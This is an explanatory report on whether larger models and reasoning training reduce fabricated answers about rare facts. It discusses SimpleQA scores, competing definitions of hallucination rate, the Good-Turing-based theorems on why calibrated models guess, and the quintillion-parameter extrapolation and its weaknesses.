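# Do larger models and reasoning training reduce made-up answers about rare facts?

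## Rare facts, fabricated answers and how tests count them

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a huge body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer many factual questions correctly without looking anything up, but they also produce plausible false statements, which researchers call hallucinations or fabrications. For OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. They also asked for his birthday and got three wrong dates.

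A birthday like this is a long-tail fact, one that appears in few of a model's training documents. The name refers to the shape of the distribution, in which a few facts appear very often in web text and most appear rarely. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note that researchers don't share a single definition. Some go by how often a fact occurs, while others mean whole languages or regions that the web covers thinly. The survey reports that on such topics, models frequently write fluent falsehoods when they should admit uncertainty.

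Developers have two main ways of making a model more capable. The first is to make it larger. They usually measure size in parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 models, for example, have 8, 70 or 405 billion. Pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text, gradually adjusts these numbers, and any facts the model learns are stored in them. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. The second way is a kind of post-training that teaches reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Here the rewards go mostly to answers in mathematics and code that software can check. The resulting reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), such models learn to try different strategies and to recognize their mistakes.

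A model fabricates an answer when it fails to produce the fact and then answers anyway instead of abstaining, that is, declining or saying "I don't know". It may fail to produce the fact because pre-training never stored it in the parameters, or because the fact is stored but the model cannot recall it when asked. A larger model has more room for facts, and a model that reasons first should catch more of its own errors, but size and reasoning training could affect storage, recall and willingness to answer differently, perhaps even in opposite directions. This report's question concerns closed-book answers, which a model gives from its parameters alone, and not those of a chatbot that can search the web for a fact such as Kalai's birthday.

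### SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts

Much of the evidence comes from one closed-book test, SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a set of 4,326 short questions with one answer each. The questions include who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) and whom the British linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985 (Akiko Kumahira).

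Human annotators wrote the questions. Each needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, that a person could have found by the end of 2023, and that a web page supported. Annotators could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, answered it wrong. Towards the end, the team replaced one of the GPT-4 models with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in somewhat easier questions and made the test more useful for small models. A second annotator answered each question without seeing the first one's answer. The team dropped every question on which the two disagreed, and also required that the two annotators' sources come from at least two different websites.

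Some faulty questions remained in the test. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 random questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The researchers read all 56 and attributed 15 to grader errors and 13 to the annotator, who had answered incompletely or misread a source. The other 28 were due to problems with the questions, such as reputable websites giving different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. The researchers therefore estimated that about 3% of the test is faulty. That is small compared with the differences between the models they tested, but it would matter when comparing two models a point or two apart near the top of the scale.

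The selection rule matters more for interpreting the scores. Every SimpleQA question had already drawn at least one wrong answer from a model, so the scores are a poor guide to how often a chatbot errs on ordinary questions. The questions also weren't chosen by counting documents, so the test measures performance on the long tail only indirectly. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, which suggests that most of the facts appeared in most models' training text, if only once or twice. About a third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people's names. A model can seldom work out these answers from other things it has learned, so they are a fair stand-in for the birthday problem.

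A ChatGPT model with written instructions grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that names the wrong footballer counts as incorrect even if it adds "I am not totally sure", because it still contradicts the reference answer. A response counts as not attempted only if the model withholds the answer altogether. Wei and colleagues did not formally study the grader, but they read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades.

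### Three measures and how they fit together

Suppose a test has *N* questions, of which a model answers *c* correctly and *w* wrongly and declines *n*. Three quantities describe the result. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model gets right, *c*/*N*. The *wrong-answer share* is *w*/*N*, again out of all questions. The *guessing rate* looks only at the questions that the model did not get right, and gives the share of these that it answered wrongly instead of declining:

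$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{w}{w+n}$$

Since every question is right, wrong or declined, *w* + *n* equals *N* − *c*, which is (1 − accuracy) × *N*. Multiplying the guessing rate by this number gives back *w*, and dividing by *N* leaves

$$\text{wrong-answer share} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{guessing rate}$$

How often a model makes up answers about rare facts depends partly on how many of those facts it fails to produce, either because it didn't store them or because it can't recall them. It also depends on how the model responds when it can't produce a fact.

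The scores that Wei and colleagues published in 2024 are now out of date, but they illustrate the identity. GPT-4o was OpenAI's main chat model at the time, and GPT-4o mini was a smaller version. o1-preview and o1-mini were the company's first reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3 models, from smallest to largest, are Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

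| Model | Correct (%) | Not attempted (%) | Wrong (%) | Guessing rate (%) | Wrong among attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 21 | 79 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 75.0 | 19.3 | 20 | 77 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 48 | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 51 | 56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 99 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 98 | 61 |
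| o1-mini | 8.1 | 28.5 | 63.4 | 69 | 89 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 84 | 53 |

GPT-4o did not correctly answer 61.8% of the questions. It guessed on about 98% of those, so it gave wrong answers to 60.8% of all questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not correctly answer 71.1%, but it guessed on only about 51% of those, so it gave wrong answers to 36.1% of all questions. Over the whole test, GPT-4o gave roughly 400 more right answers than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also made up nearly 1,100 more wrong ones.

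Model size had no consistent effect either. From GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o, accuracy rose by almost 30 points while the guessing rate hardly changed, so wrong answers fell by about as much as right answers rose. From Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3 Opus, accuracy rose by 18 points, but the share of wrong answers nearly doubled because the larger model declined far less often. One possible reason, according to OpenAI, is that a small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

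The two reasoning models gave fewer wrong answers than their chat counterparts, mostly because they declined to answer more often. o1-mini was about as accurate as GPT-4o mini, and its wrong-answer rate was 27 points lower entirely because it abstained more. o1-preview's wrong-answer rate was about 13 points lower than GPT-4o's, and higher accuracy accounted for fewer than five of those points. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reasoning training, since the models may differ in other ways too.

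The identity holds by definition, but its two factors are not independent. If GPT-4o had declined whenever it was unsure, it would also have lost the guesses that happened to be right, and its accuracy would have dropped. The guessing rate also covers a different set of questions for each model. A model that knows more has fewer questions left over, and those are probably harder.

Whether a model can tell which questions to decline depends on its calibration, the agreement between how confident it is and how often it is right. Wei and colleagues checked this in two ways. They asked models to give a percentage of confidence with each answer, and they separately asked the same question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer appeared. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy on both checks, and the larger model of each OpenAI pair was better calibrated, but the stated percentages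 were consistently too high. The models therefore had some usable information about what they didn't know, but GPT-4o made almost no use of it, declining only 1% of the time.

A single score can hide all of this. Wei and colleagues summarized each model with an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that were right, which comes to 2*c*/(2*c* + 2*w* + *n*). It puts GPT-4o (38.4) ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (35.0). They also pointed out a loophole, which is that a model can always raise its expected score by guessing when it has a better than even chance of being right. In fact, the chance only has to exceed about half the model's current F-score, or about one in five for GPT-4o. They suggested subtracting points for wrong answers instead. With one point off for each, GPT-4o scores −22.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet −7.2, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet ahead.

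### One name for several rates

Laboratories and evaluators all publish a "hallucination rate", but they do not all use the same denominator. For SimpleQA, OpenAI's rate is the wrong-answer share. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) defines the rate only as "how often the model hallucinated", but o3's accuracy of 49% and hallucination rate of 51% add up to 100%, so it must be the wrong-answer share. The *GPT-5 System Card* uses the same phrase both for this rate per question on SimpleQA and for a rate per claim, the percentage of factual claims in ChatGPT's responses that contain an error.

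Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the guessing rate. Its test of factual recall, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), divides wrong answers by all responses that aren't fully correct, including partly correct answers and abstentions. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, likewise divides by all the queries a model failed to answer correctly. A third group, which includes *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) and *KGHaluBench* (2026), leaves out abstentions and divides by attempted answers only. Claude 3 Haiku's rate on SimpleQA would be 20%, 21% or 79% under these three conventions.

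The wrong-answer share and the guessing rate are easy to confuse. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, defines the company's hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers" and reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Under that definition, correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the questions. If the 88% is instead a guessing rate, it applies only to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, and the wrong-answer share is about 40%.

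Bang and colleagues also define hallucination differently from most other researchers. They count an output as a hallucination if it conflicts with the training data or with the text the model was given, so an out-of-date answer that matches the training data is a factual error but not a hallucination. The distinction is sensible, but outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. SimpleQA avoids part of the problem by asking only questions whose answers do not change.

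A model can appear to have got better or worse depending on whether its errors are counted as a share of attempted answers or of all questions. From Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3 Opus, errors on SimpleQA fell from 77% to 61% of attempted answers but rose from 19.3% to 36.9% of all questions. The *HalluLens* results for Llama 3.1, which come from questions about Wikipedia pages, show the same reversal in models whose sizes are known. The 8-billion-parameter model declined 83% of the questions and got 48% of its attempts wrong, while the 405-billion-parameter model declined 57% and got 27% of its attempts wrong. The larger model's answers were therefore more reliable, but it gave more wrong answers overall, at about 12% of all questions against 8% for the smaller model. Its guessing rate, the share of wrong answers among questions it either declined or got wrong, was also higher, at about 17%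 against 9%. Newer models still show the pattern. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

A low guessing rate also does not mean that a model knows much. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of Artificial Analysis's test, LFM3-1.7B has one of the three lowest rates, 8%, despite having under two billion parameters. A model that declined every question would score zero, the best possible rate. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 12.2% to 4.2%, but readers cannot compare that figure with Artificial Analysis's 8% without knowing which denominator OpenAI used and how often the model declined to answer.

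## Why training on text produces guesses about facts seen once

Pre-training can lead a model to guess about rare facts even when its training text contains no errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model that predicts text well must make up certain kinds of facts, at a rate that can be estimated from the training text. The result applies to base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained.

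### Estimating what the text leaves out

The proof relies on the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It approximates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next draw will be something not yet in the sample. The estimate equals the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once.

This works because an item removed at random from the sample can stand in for the next draw. That item is new to the rest of the sample only if it occurred once, so the chance that it is new equals the share of items seen once. The estimate is close for large samples, and its error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size.

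Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, of which 800 are about 50 celebrities (16 each) and 200 are about people mentioned only once. Those 200 are 20% of the statements, so the estimate is that about one in five further statements from the same sources will be about someone the text doesn't mention. The estimate uses the share of statements rather than the share of people mentioned once, which is 80% (200 of 250).

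The argument holds even if the model memorizes all 200 birthdays that appear once in the text. Their number gives an estimate of how much the text leaves out, and the model has to guess the missing birthdays.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

Kalai and Vempala consider arbitrary facts, which follow no rule. Their example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. They make the setting as favourable as possible: every statement in the training text is true, each document contains at most one fact, and the model generates text without a prompt.

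They then assume that the model is calibrated, which here means that statements to which it gives a certain probability occur, on average, that often in real text. The previous section used the term for a model's confidence in its answers. In the birthday example, a model that only repeated what it had seen would give no probability to the 20% of statements that are about new people, so it would be miscalibrated by 20 percentage points. About 20% of a calibrated model's output must therefore be statements it has never seen. Nothing in the training text distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

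In the simplest version of the result, the following holds with at least 99% probability for a text of *n* documents:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{seen-once share} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The bars mean "number of", and the falsehoods are plausible false statements of the same kind. Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the seen-once share, so nobody can prove a general minimum much higher than that share.

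The argument does not cover errors in arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn. It also does not cover invented titles of books and articles, because titles usually appear in several places and the statistics of training do not force a model to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references may have another cause, such as limited capacity.

This first bound is too weak to be useful for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. Subtracting that from a seen-once share of 20% puts the bound below zero. The bound is useful for lunches because false combinations of person, food, place and day vastly outnumber true ones.

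### From judging statements to generating them

OpenAI's 2025 paper, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, gives a more general argument that does cover birthdays and allows for prompts and "I don't know" answers. The argument is that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them, because a model that could generate them could also recognize them.

The recognition task, which the researchers call Is-It-Valid, is a test with two kinds of examples in equal numbers. Half come from the training text and are valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test: if it gives a statement a probability above a fixed threshold, the statement counts as valid. The bound is

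$$\text{err} \ge 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where

- *V* is the set of plausible statements that are valid, and |*V*| is their number;
- *E* is the set of plausible statements that are errors, and |*E*| is their number;
- err is the probability that a statement the model generates is in *E*;
- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the model classifies wrongly, using the threshold 1/|*E*|;
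- *δ* is the gap between how often the model's own output falls above the threshold and how often the training text does.

The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives it a probability above the threshold of 1/|*E*|. A model that accepts a tenth of all false statements therefore generates them at least a tenth of the time. If the model rejects a true statement, it gives it a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. Suppose a fifth of the training text consists of such rejected statements. A fifth of the model's output must then also fall below the threshold, give or take the gap *δ*. True statements can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that output, and the rest is false. The two error rates add up to twice err_iiv because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

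After pre-training, *δ* should be small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little probability in total, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training would normally have made that change already. This fits OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which found that the base model was well calibrated and that reinforcement learning made it less so.

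### The birthday example

If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people who appear once, as before, then about 20% of new birthday questions will be about people missing from the text. For each of these people, the model can do no better than spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all, correctly for the false dates but wrongly for the true one. Its error rate is one half on a fifth of the questions, so err_iiv is 10%, and doubling it gives 20%.

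The exact theorem subtracts a little from this. With *N* training examples and a seen-once share sr, it holds with at least 99% probability that

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here |*E_c*| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for a birthday. The formula includes a 2 because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion birthday statements but about 8% with a million, because the allowance for chance is much larger with less text. OpenAI's summary that a base model should err on at least 20% of birthdays is therefore an approximation for very large texts. The researchers also prove that some calibrated model errs on no more than about 20%, so the estimate is close to exact when there is enough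 text.

### Declining as a way out

The theorem requires that the model be calibrated to its training text, that the facts have no pattern, and that training give the model no credit for declining when it lacks a fact. The theorem does not count "I don't know" as an error and allows it in the training text. But a model that matches its text declines only about as often as the text does, which is rarely, because people usually know the facts they write about. Someone writing an obituary, for example, knows the person's birthday. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that adding abstentions to the training text would not solve most of the problem.

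A model can avoid the errors by giving up calibration. In the birthday example, it could answer the 80% of questions whose answers it has seen and decline the rest. It would make no errors, but it would write "I don't know" where the text would have a date. This makes *δ* 20 percentage points, and the minimum falls to zero. The OpenAI researchers therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a system that never hallucinates because it uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

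Missing facts limit a model's accuracy, but post-training can still lower its guessing rate. Whether it does depends partly on how developers score models, since right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing. A model that declines to guess can still be well calibrated in its confidence.

### What more parameters and more text change

The number of parameters does not appear in the theorem. A model ten times larger, trained on the same text, lacks the same birthdays. If the larger model also matches the text more closely, *δ* shrinks and the minimum rises slightly.

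Size can help with facts that the training text contains. OpenAI's paper has a separate bound for models that fit the facts poorly, which replaces err_iiv with the lowest error that any model of a given type could achieve. This minimum is high for a model too small to store all the facts in its training text, and it can be lower for a larger model. Most SimpleQA facts probably appeared in the training text, so errors on that test probably come more from failing to store or recall facts than from facts missing from the text, and the share of facts seen once would predict SimpleQA scores poorly.

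More training text repeats some facts that had appeared once, but it also adds new facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents, which leaves more facts that appear only once.

The bound depends on the share of statements whose facts are seen once, though, and that share can fall even when the fraction of distinct facts seen once stays constant. Suppose the number of distinct facts grows as the 0.8th power of the amount of text. Ten times as much text then contains about 6.3 times as many distinct facts, and 6.3 times as many seen once, so the seen-once share of statements falls from 20% to about 13%. On this assumption, more text helps, but slowly. It could make things worse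 if the new text came from sources such as local newspapers, which mention many people who appear nowhere else.

### Tests and objections

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the seen-once share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%. This is consistent with the bound because miscalibration rose too. But the size of the effect varied so much between models and datasets that they did not try to derive a formula. The seen-once share is therefore a better guide to which kinds of facts a model will make up than to exactly how often it will do so.

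They also trained four small language models on invented biographies. In one of them, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%. The repetition deliberately made the model miscalibrated, as the theory suggests it should. In two models of a different design, late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8 to 10%. These reductions were measured on text the models wrote unprompted, where a model can hallucinate less by sticking to the facts it knows best. That would not help a user who asks for a particular person's birthday, and the first model's accuracy on such direct questions stayed about the same.

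Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, offer the closest published criticism of the mathematics. They note that the framework has no real notion of truth, since it counts as a "fact" any statement that the source of the text could produce. They also show that the 2023 bound needs an extra assumption, that all unseen statements are equally probable on average. Without it, the bound weakens as the text grows, and for birthdays it would guarantee nothing after a few hundred statements.

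Their own results support and extend the conclusion. Without the extra assumption or the requirement of calibration, they prove that a model hallucinates at nearly the rate at which it produces statements absent from its training text. For birthdays, about 364 in 365 of these new statements would be false on average. So miscalibration alone does not prevent hallucination, and the model also has to stop making new claims about things it hasn't seen. The proof still assumes that the model has no information about which unseen statements are true. Kalai and Vempala concede that real facts overlap and often have some pattern, which could make the true minimum hallucination rate lower than theirs.

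Others argue that every model must hallucinate. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, go through a list of all possible models and define a "true" answer for each that differs from the model's. Every model is then wrong somewhere, whatever its size. But the proof counts any output that differs from the true answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". It shows that no model can answer everything correctly, which is a weaker claim than that every model must make things up. OpenAI's example of a database that answers a fixed set of questions and declines all others is a good counterexample to the stronger claim.

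In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate?*, a post for the AI evaluation company Galileo, Bhavsar accepts the mathematics but argues that looking facts up and reasoning step by step already work around these limits. Looking up a birthday can supply what the training text lacked, though not in a closed-book test. Reasoning helps when the answer can be worked out. Kalai and colleagues found that the chat model DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out this way, so reasoning can at most help the model notice that it doesn't know the date. Kalai and colleagues add that even with web search and larger models, some questions will stay unanswerable, such as birthdays that nobody has published.

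## The estimate that rare facts would need a quintillion parameters

The theorem about facts seen once concerns what a training text leaves out, but many obscure facts do appear in the text, a few times or a few dozen times, and a larger model might learn more of those. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023; estimate first published in 2022) estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion (10^18) parameters to answer questions about such facts well. That is almost six million times as many as the largest model they tested.

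### Counting the documents behind each answer

Finding out how rare a fact is requires searching the training text for it, but a plain word search misses documents that use a different name. Kandpal and colleagues used entity linking, in which software tags each mention of a person, place or thing with a fixed identifier, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. Running it over five collections of training text, 2.1 terabytes in all, took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

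The researchers then used two standard sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which is made up of real Google searches. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, and called these the relevant documents. They dropped any question with no relevant documents, because a count of zero probably meant that the software had made a mistake. The study therefore leaves out facts that are missing from the text.

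A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. The researchers read one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions and found that 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained some useful information, so they estimate precision at about 60%. If only documents that contain the answer are counted, a question with ten relevant documents has about three. The number of relevant documents still predicts accuracy better than simpler counts do. Among questions with fewer than five relevant documents, the number of documents that mention only the question's entity, or only the answer's, had no correlation with accuracy.

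The main results come from two families of open models whose training text is public: GPT-Neo, with up to 20 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 560 million to 176 billion. Each prompt contained four sample questions with answers, followed by a fifth question for the model to answer. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model's accuracy rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant training documents increased from 10 to 10,000. It was also over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model on questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents.

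Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the Natural Questions items with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves.

### Deleting documents and training again

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether having more relevant documents in the training data causes higher accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of web text. They grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and picked 100 questions from each group. They then deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on what was left.

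On questions that originally had many relevant documents, the second model was much less accurate than the first. Both models answered the same questions, so the questions' difficulty cannot explain the drop. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but that is unlikely to account for such a large drop.

The two models differed little on questions with few relevant documents, because the first had already done poorly on them. The experiment is good evidence that models learn common facts through repeated exposure. For rare facts, it shows only that a model of this size learned very little from a handful of documents.

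### How the line reaches a quintillion

The researchers doubted that more text would solve the problem. In their results, five times as much data usually improved accuracy only slightly. The rank correlations between different text collections' document counts for TriviaQA questions ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others.

"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" plots BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of the number of parameters. The points lie close to a straight line, which accounts for 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.98). Extending the line to the accuracy of humans, or of a strong system trained for the task, gives an estimate of more than 10^18 parameters. The paper's introduction gives one quadrillion (10^15), a thousand times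 fewer, and does not explain the difference.

A straight line of this kind means that each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points. If a model with *N*₀ parameters has accuracy *A*₀, and each tenfold increase adds *b* points, the size needed for a target accuracy *A* is

$$N = N_0 \times 10^{(A - A_0)/b}$$

An example with invented accuracies shows how the estimate works. Suppose the smallest BLOOM model answers 5% of the rare questions correctly and the largest answers 15%. The largest is about 314 times the size of the smallest, or two and a half tenfold increases, so each tenfold increase adds 4 points. At that rate, going from 15% to a target of 45% takes another seven and a half tenfold increases, which brings the model to about 6 × 10^18 parameters.

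The estimate is very sensitive to the slope, because the slope is in the exponent. At 5 points per tenfold increase, reaching the same target takes about 2 × 10^17 parameters, and at 3 points it takes about 2 × 10^21. Lowering the target from 45% to 33% cuts the requirement a thousandfold, from a quintillion parameters to a quadrillion.

### Weaknesses of the estimate

The tested models span two and a half orders of magnitude in size, and the estimate lies almost seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest. A high R² does little to support the estimate, because it only measures fit within the data. In the invented example, an S-shaped (logistic) curve that passes through 5% and 15% at the same two sizes reaches 45% at about 260 trillion parameters, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the straight line requires. A straight line fitted to six evenly spaced points on the curve between those two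 sizes still has an R² of 0.98. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to models' scores on recalling scholarly references, and estimated that good performance on their rarest topic would take about 50 trillion parameters.

The target is also demanding, because the human annotators could read the relevant Wikipedia text and the trained system, by Izacard and Grave, searches for passages before it answers. The estimate is thus the size at which a model would match them from memory alone.

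Strict grading lowers the models' scores. Kandpal and colleagues accepted an answer only if it exactly matched one on the list. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) graded the same answers in two ways. A model with 1.9 billion parameters scored 19.6% on Natural Questions when the output had to contain a listed answer word for word, and 22.4% when another language model judged it. On SQuAD, a second question set, the scores were 11.4% and 17.3%. If better grading added 3 points at every size, the required size in the invented example would fall by a factor of between five and six, which is a small correction to an estimate of 10^18.

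The amount of training probably matters more. In 2022, developers trained the largest models on hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), usually in a single pass, and the line describes models trained this way. Kandpal and colleagues suggested that repeating the text might help models memorize more of it. Developers have since trained even small models on trillions of tokens. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia alone, 3.6 billion tokens repeated up to six times. These models answered 7.4% of the questions in PopQA, a test that includes many obscure subjects. OLMo 2 1B, which has the same basic design but saw about 4 trillion tokens, answered 13.9%. On questions whose subject and answer often appear together, the gap was proportionally much smaller, 66% against 74%, and the researchers attribute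 most of the overall difference to rare facts. Training on much more text can therefore nearly double a model's score without making the model larger.

The choice of text matters as well as the amount. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports on a model for the Russian assistant Alice. The developers searched the web for pages that would help answer their test questions, then looked for those pages in their training text. They had never collected 41% of the pages, and their filters had removed another 24%. In longer training runs on a much larger collection, factual scores sometimes fell, which the developers attributed to each useful fact making up a smaller share of the text. They had more success with better filtering and with rewriting factual pages in several styles, so that the same fact appeared in different words. Together, all the improvements to the text added about 5 points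 on one of their tests.

Kandpal and colleagues also drew this kind of line for BLOOM on TriviaQA and for GPT-Neo on both question sets. All the lines implied that models would have to grow dramatically, but their slopes differed, so the amount of growth did too.

Finally, storage space can't explain the estimate. At two bytes each, a quintillion parameters would take up 2 million terabytes, about a million times as much as all the text in which the researchers counted documents, so a model of that size could store every document word for word. If it still needed to be that large to answer well, the problem would have to be in how models learn facts or retrieve them from their parameters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) supports the retrieval explanation for recent models. It found that they store facts from little-read Wikipedia pages at rates close to those for popular pages, but have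 more difficulty recalling them.

### Later tests on rare facts

PopQA comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022). It has about 14,000 questions of 16 kinds, such as who directed a film or what someone's occupation is, and it measures popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and OpenAI's davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, scored 19%. If davinci-003 had about 175 billion parameters, like the original GPT-3, accuracy rose by less than 3 points per tenfold increase in parameters between the smallest model and the largest. Some of the correct answers were guesses, since a person's name often hints at their nationality.

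Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models mainly learn more popular facts, whereas Kandpal and colleagues described size as highly beneficial for rare ones. They disagree partly about what counts as rare. A fact with 90 relevant documents counts as rare in the BLOOM plot, and many subjects in PopQA are probably more obscure than that.

*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also recorded how often models declined to answer. The researchers wrote roughly 18,000 questions from databases of films, books, research papers and general knowledge. They ranked the entities in each database by popularity and divided them into head, torso and tail, each with a third of the total popularity. The tail contains most of the entities, including over 99.9% of film titles. The researchers told models to reply "unsure" when not confident. The guessing rates below are calculated from the published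 percentages.

| Model | Correct, head (%) | Correct, tail (%) | Wrong, tail (%) | Guessing rate, tail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 19.0 | 5.4 | 84.8 | 90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 22.0 | 6.3 | 91.9 | 98 |
| LLaMA 33B | 26.0 | 8.8 | 88.6 | 97 |
| LLaMA 65B | 25.9 | 8.7 | 90.9 | >99 |
| Falcon 7B | 14.5 | 4.8 | 62.0 | 65 |
| Falcon 40B | 16.2 | 4.9 | 46.6 | 49 |
| Flan-T5 3B | 3.9 | 1.3 | 15.5 | 16 |
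| Flan-T5 11B | 7.6 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 40.3 | 19.0 | 15.9 | 20 |

Size alone did not determine how often the LLaMA and Falcon models made up answers. From the smallest LLaMA model to the largest, accuracy on the tail rose by 3.3 points, but wrong answers rose by 6.1 points because the largest model almost never declined to answer. The 33- and 65-billion-parameter versions, which were trained on the same text, scored about the same. The larger Falcon model was no more accurate on the tail than the smaller one, but it gave 15 points fewer wrong answers, entirely because it declined more often.

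On the PopQA or LLaMA slope, reaching 45% accuracy would take more than 10^20 parameters, over 100 times the quintillion estimate. But GPT-4's score is a reason to distrust such extrapolations. GPT-4 scored 19% on the tail, which would take about 70 trillion parameters on the LLaMA slope. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but that would be more than 40 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model that Smith and colleagues tested three years later. Something other than size, such as better or longer training, probably accounts for much of GPT-4's lead.

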